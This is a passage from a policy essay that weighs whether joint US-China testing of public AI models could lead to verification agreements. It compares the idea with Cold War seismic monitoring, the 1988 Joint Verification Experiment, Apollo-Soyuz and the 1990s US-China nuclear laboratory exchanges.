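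Quek's experiments suggest a more unusual term. A "reducible" cost is one that a government pays at the start and can recover by keeping its word, and it was the only kind that improved credibility even when it was low. Each government could bar its own agencies from buying its country's test model until it had published the full results. The ban would be a minor inconvenience if the government published on time, but a growing one the longer it delayed. Washington already bars civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, but a temporary ban on an American company's product would be harder to defend in Congress. Quek's experiments concerned whether a government would follow through on what it had said, so they support this use only indirectly.

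Joint testing that stayed on schedule during a dispute would also be informative, as Osgood's rules imply. If Washington imposed new sanctions on a Chinese company and the Chinese team still delivered its logs the following week, American officials would learn more from that delivery than from one made when relations were good. But the organizers can't plan such a dispute, and a missed deadline might mean only that a minister had forbidden the team to send anything.

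Terms can also become so strict that hardly anyone joins. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test combined every demand above, and that 40% of sincere partners and 5% of insincere ones accepted. An official could be 77% confident that a partner who joined was sincere, but about 85 of every 100 partners would refuse, including 18 of the 30 sincere ones. Washington and Beijing would probably do better to begin with a test that both can easily accept, publish the date and terms of a harder second test at the same time, and see who joins it.

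## Whether technical exercises between rivals have led to verification before

The hope that an easy first test will lead to a harder one rests largely on the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions and treaties with detailed inspection rules followed. Bucknall and colleagues cite one such case at the start of their paper on AI cooperation. But governments often run a joint exercise after they have already decided to make an agreement, so the exercise may get credit for that earlier decision.

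The three examples usually cited as successes all concern nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground, so seismologists in other countries can detect it and estimate its size. In the 1970s and 1980s, people in Washington and Moscow disagreed about how well seismologists could do this and whether it was good enough to verify a treaty.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. The aim, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that verification was no obstacle to halting or banning nuclear tests. Researchers from three American universities had the first station running near the Soviet site by July 9, six weeks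 after the agreement, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* by Berger, Brune and colleagues.

The Soviet government had to let foreigners with instruments work within 125 miles of a secret site. The US government gave up much less, because NRDC was acting privately, whereas the academy took its direction from the Soviet state. Moscow also had a political motive, since it had stopped its own nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted Washington to do the same. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he strongly suspected the Soviets of having reasons "other than just scientific", but he expected to do valuable work anyway. For about seven months the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions to measure their instruments' sensitivity.

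In April 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey started a joint program with the Soviet academy for a larger network, with about 20 stations planned on Soviet territory and a similar number in the United States. van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the consortium negotiated the program after recognizing that Moscow would now admit foreign stations. The NRDC project therefore probably helped cause the larger one.

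It had less influence on the White House. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. Washington had passed up a similar chance after American negotiators proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979 and the Soviets accepted. The United States withheld the equipment because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

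### Twenty years of practice on earthquakes

The Group of Scientific Experts began work in 1976 under the disarmament conference in Geneva. Two young Swedish researchers had concluded that occasional meetings of experts made no progress and that a permanent group might do better. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. Their task was to design a worldwide system for detecting and locating seismic events, and it did not include negotiating a treaty.

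*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes three large trials of exchanging seismic data. In 1984 the countries mostly exchanged short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, over the network that weather services used. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which data centers in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analyzed. The third trial, which began in 1995, was a prototype of a single international center. The countries had to pay for stations and staff, but they revealed few secrets because the data came mainly from natural earthquakes.

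The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 includes a seismic network much like the one the group had tested. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismological institute, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group. Negotiators also included the other three, which detect radioactive particles, sound in the ocean and very low-frequency sound in the air, although no comparable group had spent two decades on them. The group improved the monitoring system and probably saved time for the negotiators, who could likely have agreed on a ban without its work.

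The experts' work also did not persuade governments to stop nuclear testing. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) describes a period with "little or no political appetite" for a ban, during which the group kept the idea alive. Governments changed their minds for other reasons. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989 and set off a protest movement in Kazakhstan, the Cold War ended, and in 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium. VERTIC hoped to see a similar group for nuclear disarmament, so it had reason to stress the group's benefits. Still, the group is good evidence that rivals can prepare a verification system long before they want a treaty.

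### How large were the Soviet explosions?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate took 16 years to approve it. From 1981 to 1990, American officials repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

The accusation depended on how seismologists turn the strength of a wave into the size of a bomb. They first calculate a magnitude from the waves that reach distant stations, then work back to the yield with the formula

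M = A + B log q + correction

where M is the magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from past explosions of known size, and the Americans had taken theirs from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and the correction has to remove the difference. In 1965 the Americans set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where waves also travel well, and the uncorrected Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. An error of that size would make a legal 100-kiloton test look like 375 kilotons.

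In 1977 scientific advisers to the US Air Force accepted that American estimates of the size of Soviet explosions needed a correction. They recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating the explosions. As a result, a legal Soviet test near the limit could easily appear to exceed it.

Defense officials also misdescribed the random error. Seismologists thought their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and a government that wanted to cheat couldn't know in advance that the measurement would come out low. Seismologists could also have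 combined estimates from three independent kinds of wave, which would have cut the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only after they ratified it. These figures would help each country calibrate its formulas for estimating yields from seismic signals. Senators hesitated to ratify the treaty because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately, and without ratification, American seismologists didn't get the data they needed to improve their estimates.

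### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and technicians estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The Reagan administration expected this to be accurate to within about 30%, though a one-meter error in the distance to the bomb could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

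In 1987 specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The two sides decided to try out their methods on real explosions, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At their Washington summit in December, the leaders agreed to go ahead in order to "facilitate an agreement" on verifying the 1974 treaty, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The first explosion was in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14.

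The experiment was expensive and exposed secrets. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the instruments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Dozens of Soviet scientists watched it at the American test site. In return, the Americans saw Soviet yields for the first time and brought home rock samples from the Soviet site.

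The results slightly embarrassed Washington. CORRTEX measured the American explosion at roughly 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. American officials replied that the explosion was clearly below the limit. The CORRTEX reading was within the method's margin of error, but American officials had made less allowance for error when they measured Soviet tests.

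In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the explosion in Kazakhstan, very close to the on-site measurements. They saw this as support for their earlier conclusion that past Soviet tests had complied with the treaty. The White House, however, said in a statement that day, also in the Reagan Library (1988), that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use.

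Two years later the governments finished a new protocol, which provided for on-site measurement and seismic stations inside the other country. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that the success of the experiments led to ratification. This is plausible, since the official objection to the treaty was the difficulty of measuring yields, which the experiments addressed directly. But before the scientists began drilling, relations had already improved a great deal and both leaders wanted an agreement.

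Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration exaggerated the measurement problem to avoid a complete ban on testing, and that the long effort on CORRTEX helped it do so. CORRTEX works only if the host prepares the site in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for checking a ban. Neither man was a neutral observer, since Paine worked for NRDC and van der Vink for the university consortium behind the later seismic stations. But Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, described the same strategy soon after leaving office in 1988. He wrote that some people in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it would help them hold off demands for a ban.

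Both accounts may be right. The experiment cleared the way for the 1974 treaty to take effect, and it also gave Washington something to do other than negotiate a ban. By 1990 the treaty had lost much of its importance, because the two countries had already carried out about 500 tests while observing the limit and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads. People who suspect that joint AI tests would be a way to delay rules could cite this case as easily as supporters do.

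### Apollo–Soyuz

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit, and their crews visited each other over nearly two days. Engineers from the two countries had spent three years designing a common docking system and comparing flight procedures. The crews learned each other's languages, and the Soviets showed American visitors parts of their secretive space program. The United States spent about $250 million on its share of the project.

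The 1975 Apollo-Soyuz flight was not an attempt to verify anything, and no arms agreement depended on it. It did not stop relations from worsening, and plans for another joint mission lapsed as they did. An American spacecraft did not dock with a Russian one again until 1995. Engineers then used a descendant of the 1975 docking system, so some of the technical work lasted. Russia and the United States later became partners in the International Space Station, but that happened because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

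### The nuclear laboratories

In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists also tried to build cooperation through small steps. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026), a physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory for most of this period, describes the remarkable access the Chinese gave. In June 1990 Chinese scientists showed five American visitors around their nuclear test site at Lop Nur, although they knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis.

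Access had limits, however. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues spent a week at the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons. The institute set off a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur that week, and Hecker didn't know about it at the time.

The Clinton administration had approved a formal exchange program that summer. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science because he thought it was the best way to build trust, but the State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguards for nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The program also covered verification technology, but its main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

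A scandal that began with satellite launches then ended the program. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox was investigating American companies whose satellites flew on Chinese rockets. It widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories because an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of American warheads. Its 1999 report concluded that China had stolen weapon designs. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets through spying, but said that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable and asked for a separate assessment of them. Hecker, who has his own laboratory's reputation to defend, writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. American officials discouraged further contact, and Beijing ended it.

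An attempt to restart the program failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 Hecker learned that a Chinese general wanted a letter from Washington saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official in charge could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The general insisted on both words because the Cox report had led many Chinese to believe that their own weapons scientists were thieves.

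Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material, and in 2016 a nuclear security training center they had developed together opened in Beijing. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress present this field as a model for others in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit, reports that strategic competition has since "derailed" the official contacts, though experts from both countries met at the center in July 2026.

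The exchanges made some nuclear material safer, but they didn't lead to verification of Chinese weapons. They also deserve little credit for China signing the comprehensive test ban in 1996, because Hecker's hosts had told him in 1994 that China would sign after a few more tests.

### A promise and a telephone

Two later disappointments often come up in discussions of US–China AI talks, though neither involved a joint technical exercise. The first was a 2015 promise by the two governments not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Kimmel calls the commitment short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An investigator might trace a break-in to a group of hackers, but would still have to show why they took the files and whether officials knew.

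Before the leaders signed, specialists from both countries could have examined some old break-ins together to see whether they agreed on who was responsible. No joint exercise could have revealed anyone's intentions, but this one might have led to narrower wording. A promise not to release models with "dangerous capabilities" would be similarly weak if nobody had tried to apply the phrase to a real model.

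The Defense Telephone Link, which existed for emergencies, failed in another way. During the Chinese spy balloon incident of 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use it to reach his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Regular practice might have fixed a technical fault or an unclear procedure, but it would have helped little if Chinese leaders had decided not to talk. Governments could likewise forbid two AI laboratories to answer each other, even after the laboratories had worked together for years.

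### Sharing safety technology with a rival

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter argues that whether countries help their rivals make nuclear weapons safer depends largely on how complicated the safety technology is. A country can share a simple device by explaining the general idea. A complicated one requires practical know-how, which specialists mostly pass on by working together, and they need time to learn how to do this without revealing weapon secrets.

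According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It could do so because the first locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Hecker recounts that when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's test site, Chinese specialists told him they wanted the technology too. Agnew was in favor but couldn't persuade the US government. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had got help from Russia instead.

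Some AI safety knowledge, like that behind the early locks, can be shared without direct contact. For example, CAISI could publish a list of settings that evaluators should record, and a Chinese laboratory could use it without meeting an American. Elicitation and debugging depend more on practice. In the Llama pilot, the three institutes had to read the model's answers together to find out why their scores differed. If Ding is right, joint tests could build the working relationships that more difficult exchanges would need. But even though Agnew knew the Chinese scientists personally and wanted to help them, officials in Washington still made the decision.

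### The exercises that people forget

Supporters of joint testing mostly cite exercises that a treaty followed. These cases are easier to find because people write memoirs and hold anniversary conferences about successful treaties, while few write about workshops that produced no agreement. Suppose rivals had held 20 technical exercises and verification had followed four. If historians described all four successes but only four of the 16 failures, a reader would think that verification follows half of such exercises, when it had followed only one in five.

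Technical talks on nuclear testing did not always lead to verification. In July 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to study how to monitor a test ban. They largely agreed on the science, and the British proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, which would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to check the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Nobody built the posts, and five years later the nuclear powers banned tests everywhere except underground, where verification was hardest.

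Even a count that included failures would be biased, because governments usually approve joint exercises when relations are already improving. The 1988 experiment followed a friendly summit, so the same goodwill may have produced both the experiment and the protocol. To separate the effects of goodwill and joint exercises, a historian would need cases where governments had one without the other. The Group of Scientific Experts comes closest to an exercise without goodwill, and it had to wait almost 20 years. The Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which critics of AI agreements often cite, are examples of broken promises, so they offer little evidence about technical exercises.

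People can also remember the failures better than the successes, because a technical success may go unnoticed when all it does is prevent an accident. Many Americans heard about the Cox report, but very few heard about the safer storage of radioactive material in Beijing.

### Which case a public-model test resembles

The five joint exercises differ in ways that matter for AI testing.

| Exercise | Was there a limit to verify? | Secrets exposed | Did both governments want an agreement? | What followed |
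|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Yes, an existing limit and a possible ban | Some | Moscow more than Washington | A larger seismic network |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | A possible ban | Few | Not for most of the period | The test ban's seismic network |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes, 150 kilotons | Many | Yes, on the 1974 treaty | The 1990 protocol |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | No | Some | Not relevant | No joint docking for 20 years |
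| US–China laboratories, 1990s | No | Many | No | Safer civilian nuclear material |
| Joint test of a public AI model | Not yet | Few | Not at present | Unknown |

Testing a public model has less in common with the Joint Verification Experiment than with the other precedents, though supporters of AI cooperation often mention it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had a signed treaty with a numerical limit, and they disagreed about how to verify it. Each side also gave credible evidence of its commitment by letting the other's specialists onto a nuclear test site. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI, and two teams testing downloaded copies of Qwen would not need access to each other's facilities.

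The Group of Scientific Experts is a closer parallel to joint AI testing. Its members had no treaty and little prospect of one. They practiced on earthquakes, which any country can record, much as anyone can download an open-weight model. They also spent years on dull but necessary details, such as the format stations use to report a signal.

The comparison is weaker on the most important point, which is detecting secret activity. Earthquakes and nuclear explosions send out the same kinds of waves, so seismologists who practiced on public events were also learning to detect secret explosions. Testing a public model gives no such practice in finding hidden training. The group's experience therefore supports only the claim that joint testing can produce common methods for measuring capability.

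Another difficulty is that AI models change every few months, whereas the way rock carries seismic waves did not change between 1976 and 1996. The group did repeat its trials, partly because its members went from sending telex messages at the start to sending recordings by satellite by 1991. AI evaluators would have to repeat theirs much more often. If the two governments ran one test before a summit and then stopped, it would have more in common with Apollo–Soyuz than with the group's trials.

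Politically, the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s are the closest case, because they involved the same two governments and similar suspicions. Using a public model would protect the testers from accusations that they had handed over secret weights, but not from a scandal that started elsewhere, as the Cox investigation did. American agencies already accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and others of copying American models, and a congressional inquiry into that could easily spread to any American team working with a Chinese laboratory. The program might be safer in universities. After the laboratory exchanges ended, Hecker moved to Stanford and held workshops with some of the same Chinese scientists for nearly two decades. But university researchers can't commit their governments to anything, and their results would take longer to reach officials.

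Organizers could make a test more like the successful cases by choosing a question on which the two sides already disagree. For example, DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of how far V4 Pro trailed the best American models differed by about six months. As with the Soviet explosions, the disagreement depends partly on how each side calibrates its measurements. A joint test could show which measurement choices account for the difference, and any future limit on capability would need an agreed way to measure it. No AI agreement depends on the result, however, whereas the 1988 test addressed a question that was holding up a signed treaty.
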